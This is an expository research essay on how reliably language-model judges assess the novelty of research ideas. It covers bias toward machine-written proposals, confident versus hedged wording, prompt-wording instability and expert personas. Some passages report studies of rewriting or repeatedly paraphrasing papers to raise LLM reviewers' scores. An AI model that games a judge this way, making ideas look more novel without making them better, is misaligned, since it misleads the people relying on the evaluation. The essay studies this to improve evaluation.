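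Eight human proposals are too few to measure the size of the bias precisely. The physicists' average ratings were nearly tied, but the real difference could be perhaps half a point in either direction. The physicists, who also co-wrote the paper, often disagreed with each other. The AI reviewers' preference was more consistent. They rated the machine-written proposals higher on average in all eight projects, whereas the physicists preferred the human proposal in five.

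In Liu and colleagues' study, the human and machine-written plans for each project shared the same central idea, so they would have been about equally novel. The study therefore shows that a preference for machine-written plans can arise even when the underlying idea is the same. Nobody was asked to score novelty, so we can't tell from this study whether the preference would carry over to novelty scores.

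### Preference or leniency?

A judge that scores weak work generously can appear to favour machine-written work if that work is weaker. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. It used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews were written with substantial help from a language model.

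After accounting for paper quality, Sharma and colleagues found no sign that machine-assisted reviews at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 favoured machine-assisted papers. These reviews scored machine-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, and ordinary papers only 0.25 points higher. But the machine-assisted papers were weaker on average, with unassisted reviewers giving them a mean score of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for ordinary papers, and machine-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general.

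In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers preferred the machine-written paper in 66% of comparisons between papers on the same topic, and the human-written one in 26%. Win rates alone can't establish whether this reflects a bias, better machine-written papers or both.

Leniency towards weak work does not explain the physics results. The physicists rated both groups of proposals equally, so a lenient reviewer should have raised both by similar amounts. Leniency also does not explain why the judges in RQ-Bench reversed the experts' preference, because it would narrow the gap between a good question and a poor one without changing which scored higher.

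### Which features of the text could matter?

The AI reviewers in the physics study cited uniform structure, impersonal prose, long lists of tools, and timelines in round numbers as signs of machine writing. They associated human authorship with citations to particular papers, exact parameter values, unusual jargon, and cautious plans, such as testing a method on simulations before using real data. These features may not be what affected the scores. Testing whether they did requires changing one feature of a text while keeping the research the same.

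Kousha and Thelwall searched the abstracts of their 99,245 articles for 282 phrases that explicitly claim novelty, such as "the first time" and "a novel approach", and found at least one in about 17.5% of them. ChatGPT scored these abstracts higher for originality, by an average of 0.07 to 0.13 points on a four-point scale, depending on the broad field. Abstracts that made more than one kind of novelty claim scored higher still.

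Even apart from real differences in novelty, the phrases may not cause the higher scores. Longer abstracts have more room for such phrases and may score higher for other reasons. Comparing these scores with expert scores for each article would help, but the UK's research assessment exercise had deleted the expert scores, so Kousha and Thelwall had only the average for each department's articles.

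Relative to these averages, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases more favourably than other articles in 33 of 34 subject areas. This could mean that ChatGPT gives the phrases too much weight, or that a department's most original articles are the most likely to contain them. In the second case, ChatGPT would be right to rank those articles above the department's average.

Rewriting the same paper with stronger or weaker claims avoids this problem. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, producing one version of each that described its claims and novelty more assertively and another that did so more cautiously. Averaged across five LLM reviewers, the assertive versions scored 0.19 points higher than the originals on a ten-point scale, and the cautious versions 0.35 points lower.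 The effect varied considerably between reviewers.

These figures are for overall scores, so the effect on a separate novelty score could be larger or smaller. The rewriting models were instructed to preserve the scientific content, but they could also change captions and how results were presented throughout the paper, so some of the changes may have affected more than tone.

A larger experiment found that LLM reviewers favour confident wording even when the rewriting isn't specifically about novelty. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers without changing the methods, evidence or findings. Six LLM reviewers each scored both versions. All six preferred the confident version more often than the cautious one, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0.

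Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for the confident version, scoring it higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. The confident versions averaged 4.6 and the cautious ones 4.2. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, 21% of papers would have passed only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. A small average difference can change many decisions when scores lie close to the threshold.

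Heavy hedging lowers scores more reliably than extra confidence raises them. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. The cautious versions were unusually heavily hedged, with 13.6 expressions such as "may" or "appears" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

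Hedging may also change a paper's content. "The method appears to improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", and a reviewer could reasonably find it less impressive. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not have people review the rewritten papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models are more sensitive to hedging than human reviewers are.

The same researchers also compared versions that resembled the English of native and non-native speakers. None of the six reviewers showed a significant preference for either. A wider vocabulary is therefore less likely than confident wording to explain why judges sometimes favour machine-written text. If researchers hedge more than language models do, this could lead judges to prefer machine-written proposals. Adding hedges to machine-written proposals and removing them from human ones would test this. Hedging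 is a poor explanation for the RQ-Bench results, though, because a single question of about 25 words leaves little room for it.

An older experiment found that exaggerated claims barely changed a model's review scores. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert exaggerated claims of originality into 508 accepted ICLR 2024 papers and remove citations to closely related work. They expected lower scores, because a careful reviewer should doubt such claims. When GPT-4o reviewed the altered papers, the average score for contribution fell by 0.03 on a four-point scale and the overall score by 0.04 on a ten-point scale. Neither change was statistically significant.

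This result suggests that GPT-4o either failed to notice the missing related work or gave it little weight, which would be a serious weakness in a judge of novelty. However, the two edits may have cancelled each other out, if the new claims raised some scores and the missing citations lowered others. The result also does not show that the reviewer would overlook a small contribution, because the research itself stayed the same.

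GPT-4o also acted as a meta-reviewer, who reads the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply before recommending a decision. It scored the papers with exaggerated claims 0.08 to 0.47 points higher than the originals, depending on the prompt. Papers to which GPT-4o had added typos and awkward sentences gained almost as much, 0.06 to 0.47 points, so the claims of originality were probably not the main cause of the increase, which Li, Li and colleagues took as a failure to detect exaggeration. They suggest that GPT-4o preferred text it had written itself. Its scores did not rise when it acted as an ordinary reviewer, which is evidence against that explanation.

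Wording could have a larger effect when someone keeps revising it to raise a judge's score. Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment by Kaneko with 640 machine-learning manuscripts that conferences had not accepted. A program repeatedly paraphrased only the abstracts, using an LLM reviewer's scores as feedback, and ratings of the full papers rose for all three models tested. A research system that revises its ideas until a judge approves them could accidentally make the description of an idea more persuasive without making the idea more novel.

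## How much does the wording of the prompt change the verdict?

A judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions as well as the wording of the idea. Sternlicht and colleagues tested this by changing one feature of their reference set-up at a time and having each judge reassess the same ideas. Deleting a single statement about what earlier reviewers had thought changed one judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs.

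### Labels from reviewers' own words

Sternlicht and colleagues took the ideas for their test from ICLR 2026, where expert reviewers had already assessed their novelty. They used a language model to pick out the passages about novelty from the reviews, and did not count general praise, complaints about missing citations, or remarks that novelty was hard to assess. Among the passages used, one reviewer called a paper the first attempt of its kind they had seen, and another wrote that a proposed method was extremely close to an existing one called NEAT.

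A paper qualified only if its reviewers agreed unanimously about its novelty and its ratings were among the highest or lowest in its research area. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only abstracts, but these usually contained what the reviewers were commenting on. Of the 47 passages that the doctoral student confirmed, only one concerned something missing from the abstract.

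The labels have two weaknesses. The novel papers had higher ratings overall, so a judge could do well partly by recognising general quality. Some of the reviewers' opinions may also have come from language models. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the detection company Pangram classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Each paper had nearly four reviews on average, so if the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 60% of papers had at least one.

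### Is the generated idea really less novel?

Sternlicht and colleagues built two sets of 154 pairs of ideas. The human-only set pairs each novel idea with a less novel one from the same research area, such as generative models. The mixed set replaces the less novel human idea with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude received only the area's name and instructions to think through possible directions and write a novel idea as a short abstract.

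The mixed set assumes that the generated idea is less novel than the human one. This need not contradict the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, in which the generated ideas were selected from thousands. Here a single unselected idea is compared with a paper whose reviewers all praised its novelty.

The computer science professor compared 30 pairs to test this assumption, mostly pairs where it seemed most likely to fail. They included all 21 mixed pairs on which the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had failed to choose the human idea. Another four were mistakes by the same judge on ideas written by GPT-5.4, and it had judged the other five correctly. Without knowing where the ideas came from, the professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel. The professor called one of them, a plan to unify several kinds of machine learning, a "standard, generic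 and vague combination of standard things".

One expert might have a consistent bias, for example against vague proposals, but random error could not produce 30 out of 30. The assumption is therefore reasonable for Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas, but less certain for other models' ideas, since the professor saw only four of those. When Sternlicht and colleagues used other models to generate the less novel ideas, some judges chose the human idea less than half the time. Those judges may have been wrong more often, or some of the generated ideas may have been more novel than the human ones.

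### Five changes to the prompt

The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their training data had to end before the ICLR deadline, which excluded newer models. According to *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026), Ai2, the research institute behind the study, has released the data and code, so others can run newer models on the same pairs.

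Two of the changes shorten the reference prompt. The "no warnings" version omits the three warnings that follow the definition of novelty, including the one against crediting haphazard combinations of common methods. The "no definition" version omits both the warnings and the definition.

The other three versions use a much shorter prompt, adapted from one in which Si and colleagues asked which of two papers a conference had accepted. It has no definition of novelty and asks for the answer alone, without written reasoning. The versions differ in the question they ask:

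- "Which was judged novel?" tells the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference judged one idea novel and the other not, and asks it to identify the novel one.
- "Which is novel?" leaves out the reviewers and simply asks which idea is novel.
- "Which was judged more novel?" tells the judge that reviewers found one idea more novel than the other, and asks which.

Every version of the prompt gives the judge the role of a reviewer, so these comparisons don't show how that role affects the verdict. The table gives the percentage of mixed pairs in which each judge chose the human idea, with ties counted as failures.

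| Judge | Reference | No warnings | No definition | Which was judged novel? | Which is novel? | Which was judged more novel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 18.2 | 23.4 | 60.4 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 92.2 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 58.4 | 79.2 | 56.5 | 50.6 |
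| GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 79.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 | 59.7 |

Deleting the statement about the reviewers changes the question from "Which was judged novel?" to "Which is novel?", and it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 52.6 points. GPT-5.2, from the same developer, lost only 5.8. On human-only pairs, GPT-5.4 fell only 7.1 points, from 83.1% to 76.0%, so a developer who tried both prompts on human ideas alone might have thought the choice between them unimportant. Claude Opus 4.6, however, lost 20.8 points on human-only pairs.

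Removing the warnings lowered every judge's score on mixed pairs, by between 5.8 and 21.4 points. On human-only pairs, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a significant drop, of 9.7 points. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest this is because generated ideas more often rely on the trivial combinations that the reference prompt warns against. But the deletion also removed the other two warnings, so they may have mattered too. When the judges assessed one idea at a time, the same deletion helped some and hurt others.

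All six judges did better on mixed pairs when the prompt had no definition than when it had the definition without the warnings. Without the warnings, the definition's allowance for non-trivial combinations may have led the judges to credit almost any combination.

These models have some skill at the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged ideas one at a time with the reference prompt, its macro-F1 was 0.889 on the mixed set and 0.806 on the human-only set. The first figure implies that it accepted 124 of the 154 human ideas and only 4 of the generated ones. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 on the mixed set was 0.705. It correctly rejected all 154 generated ideas, but also rejected 84 of the human ones. All the human ideas came from the extremes of the rating scale, and the judges would probably do worse on the middling ideas that make up most of a conference's submissions.

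### Showing instability without trusting the labels

The labels affect the accuracy figures but not the evidence of instability. In this invented example, one judge assesses ten pairs with two different prompts. H means the judge chose the human idea, and G means it chose the generated one. The human idea is labeled as more novel in every pair.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
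| Prompt A | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | G |
| Prompt B | H | H | H | G | G | G | G | G | G | H |

Prompt A is right nine times and prompt B four times. The verdicts must therefore differ on at least five pairs, and here they differ on seven. In six of those pairs only A is right, and in one only B is. In general:

difference in accuracy = share where only A is right − share where only B is right

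share of differing verdicts ≥ share where only A is right + share where only B is right

The share of differing verdicts therefore can't be smaller than the difference in accuracy. If the labels for the first five pairs were wrong, prompt A would be right four times and prompt B three times. The two would look almost equally accurate, but their verdicts would still differ on seven pairs.

GPT-5.4 chose the human idea in 144 of the 154 mixed pairs when the prompt mentioned the reviewers' verdict, and in 63 when it did not. At least 81 verdicts (52.6%) therefore changed. At most 101 changed, because the model must have chosen the human idea under both prompts in at least 144 + 63 − 154 = 53 pairs.

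When two prompts produce different verdicts on a pair, at most one can be right. If 52.6% of the verdicts differ, the prompts' average accuracy can't exceed 73.7%. Better labels could change which prompt looks accurate, but they couldn't raise this limit.

### Presentation order and ties

With "Which is novel?", the judges' six calls on each mixed pair, half of them in each order, produced these results.

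| Judge | Human idea | Tie | Generated idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 | 25 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90 | 57 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 112 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87 | 11 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 117 | 7 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 15 | 76 |

GPT-5.4 did badly because it often chose the generated idea, even though it had rejected every one of those ideas when it judged them one at a time with the reference prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower with this question than with the reference prompt, but mainly because of ties, as it chose the generated idea only once.

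Claude Opus 4.6 must have chosen by position in many of those ties, consistently picking whichever idea came first, or whichever came second. It tied on 27% of pairs and chose the generated idea on less than 1%. Random inconsistency would give a different pattern, since a judge that tossed a coin for each call would tie on 31% of pairs but also choose the generated idea on 34%.

How researchers treat ties can change which judge looks better. If ties count as wrong, GPT-5.2 beats Claude Opus 4.5 with this prompt by 76.0% to 58.4%. If ties earn half credit, it leads by only 78.2% to 77.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 would be the better choice for a team that could send ties to a human expert, since it made 7 outright mistakes against GPT-5.2's 30.

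A model can also score below 50% without doing worse than guessing, because ties count against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.6% with the reference prompt, but it tied on 54 pairs and chose the human idea over the generated one in 61 of the other 100. Both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied about twice as often on mixed pairs as on human-only ones.

### Does asking repeatedly help?

Asking a model to judge the same pair more times mostly turns ties into decisions. When Sternlicht and colleagues cut the number of calls per pair from six to two, one in each order, the share of mixed pairs on which Claude Opus 4.5 tied rose from 18.2% to 33.1%. All six judges lost between 2.6 and 9.7 points of accuracy when ties counted as wrong, but no judge lost more than 2.6 points when ties got half credit.

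Making more calls does little to reduce the effect of the prompt. Deleting the statement about the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's score by 59.1 points with two calls per pair and by 52.6 points with six. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the ideas in the mixed set one at a time, its macro-F1 was 0.889 with three calls per idea and 0.902 with one, a difference well within the margin of error. Judging the whole set cost $14.74 with three calls per idea and $4.91 with one.

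*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) shows the limits of averaging repeated runs when a model scores overall quality. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, rated 11,513 papers from their abstracts three times. Single runs were very noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.363 between the rankings from any two. But in a sample of 230 papers, averaging up to five runs barely improved the model's decisions about which papers to reject. With a pass mark of 6, kappa stayed between 0.046 and 0.052 regardless of the number of runs. Moving the pass mark so that the model rejected about the right share of papers raised kappa from 0.046 to 0.288 with a single run.

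Averaging removed random variation, but the scores were still too high for that pass mark. Similarly, if a prompt consistently biases a judge towards one kind of idea, repeating it makes the verdict more stable but doesn't remove the bias.

### Changing how the idea is presented

Differences in style between human- and machine-written abstracts could have made the judges sensitive to the prompt. To test this, Sternlicht and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 turn every abstract into a short plan that stated the purpose of the research and the mechanism for achieving it. The plans were meant to keep each idea's content while giving them all the same format.

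With the reference prompt, the new format changed accuracy on mixed pairs by between −11.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and +1.9 points (GPT-5.4). But it made GPT-5.4 even more sensitive to the statement about the reviewers. In the new format, deleting that statement lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on mixed pairs from 90.3% to 22.1%, so at least 68.2% of its verdicts changed. On human-only pairs, the deletion lowered its accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 7.1 in the old format.

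Differences in prose style therefore probably don't explain the instability, though the plans could differ in other ways, such as how specific the proposed method is. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the judges, but the effect on GPT-5.4 can't come from a preference for its own wording, because the same model rewrote both ideas in each pair.

### What the sentence about reviewers may change

The experiments show that the statement about the reviewers matters, but not why. The statement may change the judge's task from assessing novelty itself ("Which is novel?") to predicting what reviewers said ("Which was judged novel?"). In a mixed pair, reviewers had seen only the human idea, so a judge could find the expected answer by working out which idea looked more like a real conference submission.

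The results partly fit this explanation. Compared with the reference prompt, "Which was judged novel?" improved all six judges on mixed pairs, by 5.8 to 29.2 points. On human-only pairs, where both ideas came from real submissions, it made no significant difference for any judge. But "Which was judged more novel?" also mentions reviewers, and every judge chose the human idea less often with it than with the reference prompt.

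Telling the model that reviewers found one idea novel and the other not may instead set a standard, because it suggests that an idea has to reach the level of a top conference. A vague proposal to unify several fields might fall short of that level but still seem "more novel" than a precise new method, because its goal is more ambitious. This would explain why the two questions about reviewers gave such different results. It could also explain GPT-5.4's poor results with "Which is novel?", which sets no standard.

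Both explanations are speculative but testable. Researchers could ask each judge separately which idea came from a real submission and check whether its answers matched its novelty verdicts. They could also include pairs in which experts found the generated idea more novel. If the statement still pushed judges towards the human idea in those pairs, recognition of real papers would be the better explanation.

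On either interpretation, the prompt that did best on mixed pairs would be hard to use honestly on newly generated ideas. Those ideas have no conference reviews, so the prompt's statement would be false, and often neither idea in a pair is novel.

The two questions differ slightly in meaning, so the 52.6-point drop also doesn't measure how judges respond to harmless rewording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two prompts with the same meaning, both asking for a fair comparison of two answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged ten questions 20 times with each prompt. In 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question, the answer that won most often differed between the two prompts. With so few cases and two small, older models, this is only a rough indication of how often rewording matters.

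*JudgeSense* (2026) is a much larger test, with 880 items and 25 judges. Because a judge can change its verdict even when the same prompt is repeated, the test compares each judge's agreement across different wordings with its agreement across repeats of one wording. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with ordered scores and by at most 0.057 on the others. Neither test concerned novelty, but both suggest that rewording a question without changing its meaning has a real effect, usually much smaller than the drop in GPT-5.4's accuracy.

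### Comparing two idea generators

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested how the prompt affects comparisons between models. The judges compared Claude Opus 4.5's ideas with Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and GPT-5.4's with GPT-5.1's, using 154 pairs of ideas from the same research areas for each comparison. Nobody knew which model's ideas were more novel, so the researchers looked only at how the verdicts changed with the prompt. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Ties don't count as wins.

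| Judge | Reference | Which was judged novel? | Which is novel? | Which was judged more novel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 66.9 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.7 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 61.7 | 64.3 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, changing the prompt's wording raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of wins by 28.6 points, from well below half to two-thirds, which is too much to be due to chance. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred its own ideas, because it may have judged many pairs to be ties, as it did on the mixed set.

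The GPT judges were much steadier. In both comparisons, changing the prompt moved the stronger model's share of wins by at most 7.1 points with any GPT judge, and the stronger model won more than half of the pairs with all four prompts.

Individual verdicts changed more often than the totals. Switching prompts changed between 13.0% and 25.3% of the GPT judges' verdicts and between 26.0% and 56.5% of the Claude judges'. Some would have changed anyway if the judge had run the same prompt again. Sternlicht and colleagues don't report how many, so the wording may explain only part of the change, especially at the lower end of the range.

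GPT-5.4 was the judge most sensitive to wording when it compared human ideas with generated ones, but among the least sensitive when it compared ideas from the two Claude models. Deleting the statement about the reviewers moved its score by 52.6 points in the first comparison and 4.5 points in the second.

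## Does telling the model it is a professor make it a better judge?

The prompts that Sternlicht and colleagues compared all gave the judge the role of a reviewer. Many developers instead tell the judge that it is a senior professor with many publications. Such descriptions change how models write and how generously they score, but there is much less evidence that they help a model tell which of two ideas is more novel.

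### The parts of a professor prompt

A prompt that begins "You are a professor" usually contains more than a job title. The invented examples below show five parts that often appear together.

| Part | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "You are a distinguished professor" | Tone, confidence and amount of detail |
| Field | "of machine learning" | Which earlier work the model recalls |
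| Temperament | "You are a very strict reviewer" | How high the scores are overall |
| Supplied knowledge | "Your own papers showed the following" | Which earlier work the model can compare with the idea |
| Standard | "Is this novel enough for ICLR?" | How new an idea must be to pass |

Telling a model it is a professor doesn't add to its knowledge of the literature, because its training is the same whatever the prompt calls it. It still can't recall a paper that appeared after its training data ended. The instruction is also the same for every idea, so it contains no information about which ideas are new.

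A role could still affect how well the model uses what it knows. "Transformer" means a device that changes voltage in electrical engineering and a kind of neural network in machine learning, so naming the field could direct the model to the right body of work. Calling it a professor might also prompt a more careful comparison with earlier papers, though only an experiment can show whether it does.

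Personas used in practice often combine several traits. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which simulated reviewers assess research ideas. One persona is a senior researcher with over 20 years of reviewing experience who rejects ideas by default and assumes that novelty is low until proven otherwise. If a model gave low novelty scores in this role, the effect might come entirely from those default judgments rather than from the 20 years of experience.

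### What expert personas do in other tasks

Expert personas can make models worse at recalling facts. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested personas of different lengths on six open models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In a separate example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given the persona of a mathematics expert.

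The same personas improved some written answers. On open-ended tasks scored out of 10 by an LLM judge, they raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, and also helped with writing. Coding scores fell by 0.65. Hu and colleagues note that the science persona led the model to structure its answers in a way that suited the judge, without adding any facts.

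Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar trade-off with 1,140 questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, as a generic expert, and in one of 38 detailed roles, such as cardiologist or corporate lawyer. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows three of these scores and the average of all six. The last row shows results for the better of two methods for choosing a detailed role.

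| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Chosen role | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

The roles made the answers seem more expert and less clear, but no more accurate. Chosen roles made advice slightly better and explanations somewhat worse.

These two studies used older or smaller models. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had given a model a role, and wrote a second version of each task without the role. With the role, answers from seven of the eight models scored higher on depth of expertise, by up to 20 points out of 100. Correctness also rose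 in seven models, by up to 9 points, but fell by almost 5 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Personas may therefore reduce accuracy less in newer models, at least in open-ended answers. However, another language model graded correctness, and it may have given answers credit for sounding expert.

All eight models became 17 to 30 points worse at following explicit instructions, such as word limits, forbidden words and fixed output formats. A novelty judge also has to follow instructions, such as to disregard feasibility and end with a single digit. Ji and colleagues tested only instructions that a program can check, so their results don't show whether a professor persona would make a judge more likely to let feasibility affect its verdict.

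Earlier research gives little reason to expect a large benefit from telling a model it is a professor. Ji and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2025 Wharton report by Basil and colleagues, as evidence that personas' effects on test accuracy can be small, uneven and hard to predict. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

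None of these studies concerned novelty. The most consistent gain was in how expert the answers seemed. This could be a disadvantage in a judge, because users may trust a verdict more when it comes with an expert-sounding explanation, even if the verdict is no better.

### The same papers, reviewed in different roles

*PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 review machine-learning papers as a professor, a PhD student, an undergraduate and an industry expert. The models could give a score of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 8 meant "accept, good paper".

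Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 57.7% more 8s when told it was a PhD student than with the study's ordinary prompt, and 53.5% more when told it was a professor. GPT-4o's largest increase was 51.3%, as an industry expert, and DeepSeek-V3's largest was 20.5%. These increases are relative to each model's results with the ordinary prompt, so if Claude gave 30% of papers an 8 with that prompt, for example, it would give an 8 to about 47% as a PhD student.

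The ordinary prompt also assigned a role, describing the model as a highly experienced researcher and a very strict reviewer, and it warned the model not to give high scores to everything. The four role prompts left out this warning, which could explain much of the increase. Claude's scores rose by similar amounts whether the prompt called it a leading professor or a student still learning the basics, which suggests that the stated level of expertise did not cause the change.

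The role prompts also set different standards. The industry expert prompt required the model to emphasise practical usefulness and whether a method would work at scale, and the most prominent topical word in GPT-4o's reviews changed from "theoretical" to "scalability". Even the same careful reviewer could reasonably give a paper different scores under the two standards.

The role-play experiment compared scores and vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether any role made the models more accurate. The extra 8s were probably not an improvement, because even with the ordinary prompt the models tended to score rejected papers higher than human reviewers did.

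Concrete instructions can change a review a great deal without giving the model a new role. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one that only encouraged a natural, human-sounding style and one that required references to particular parts of the paper. The reviews scored 15.0 for specificity with the ordinary prompt, 7.2 with the style prompt and 47.4 with the concrete instructions. These differences partly reflect the models following their instructions. More specific reviews were also not always more trustworthy, since the reviews written with concrete instructions had less support for their claims (0.50, compared with 0.77 for the style prompt).

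### Higher scores or a better ranking?

A persona can bring a judge's scores closer to the experts' without improving how well it ranks ideas by novelty. In this invented example, experts and a judge score five ideas from 1 to 10. The judge scores them first with no role in its prompt, then again with each of two professor prompts.

| Idea | Experts | No role | Professor prompt 1 | Professor prompt 2 |
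|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average score | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Average distance from the experts | | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Rank correlation with the experts | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Professor prompt 1 adds two points to every score. This brings the average close to the experts' and reduces the typical error, but the judge still ranks C first and D above B. Adding two points to the original scores would give the same result without a persona.

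Professor prompt 2 leaves the average score and the typical error unchanged, but puts all five ideas in the right order. With this prompt, a research team that wants to keep A, B and C, the experts' top three, can keep every idea that scores at least 4. No cut-off would work with the other two prompts, because both put D above B.

A persona that makes a judge more generous can make its ranking worse if the scale has few possible scores. On the scale that Chen and colleagues used, a judge might give one paper a 6 and a better one an 8. If the persona raises the first score to 8 and leaves the second unchanged, the judge ranks the two papers equally.

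### Giving the judge a scientist's own ideas

Bao and colleagues' basic prompt already described the judge as an experienced scientist assessing hypotheses related to its own paper. Their persona condition added the hypotheses from the paper of the scientist whose ratings the judge was meant to match, so it tested the effect of extra knowledge rather than of a title.

Telling the model it is a professor helped in most settings, though only slightly. A plausible reason is that the scientists gave lower novelty scores to hypotheses that resembled their own. An increase of 0.2 on Bao and colleagues' similarity measure was associated with a drop of about 0.6 points on the nine-point novelty scale. A model that is given a scientist's earlier proposals can take some of this effect into account.

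The persona brought no significant improvement for o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. It made the novelty verdicts less accurate when the scientist's hypotheses and the papers found online led to different conclusions about what was new. If a hypothesis was unlike anything the scientist had proposed but matched a published paper, it would seem new based on the persona but not based on the search. The scientist might still have given it a high score, because the survey's definition of novelty did not take other published work into account.

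The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of calling a model a professor. The task the persona helped with, predicting one known scientist's ratings, is also narrower than judging novelty in general. A developer who wants to know whether an idea is new to a whole field has no single scientist's views to supply, and adding one person's could make the verdict reflect the gaps in that person's reading.

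### Panels of simulated reviewers

Some systems give one model several personas and combine their verdicts, much as a conference combines its reviewers' verdicts. In InnoEval, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the personas and, in the main tests, also played them. Five randomly chosen personas judge each idea. Each persona has a score for familiarity with the literature, which determines how much of the evidence from papers the system withholds. For a persona with a score of 8 out of 10, it withholds a random 20%.

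Qiao and colleagues tested InnoEval on 217 ideas extracted from ICLR and NeurIPS papers. It correctly predicted whether the conference had accepted the paper in 75.6% of cases, whereas always predicting rejection would have been right in 63.6%. The system did worse without personas. Using several personas also worked better than asking the model the same number of times without them, and adding more personas kept helping after the gains from plain repetition had levelled off. But when the system ranked a group of ideas, using a single persona gave worse results than using none.

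This is the best evidence here that personas can help a model assess research ideas, but conference decisions depend on much more than novelty. The personas also see different amounts of the evidence, so some of the benefit may come from that difference rather than from the roles.

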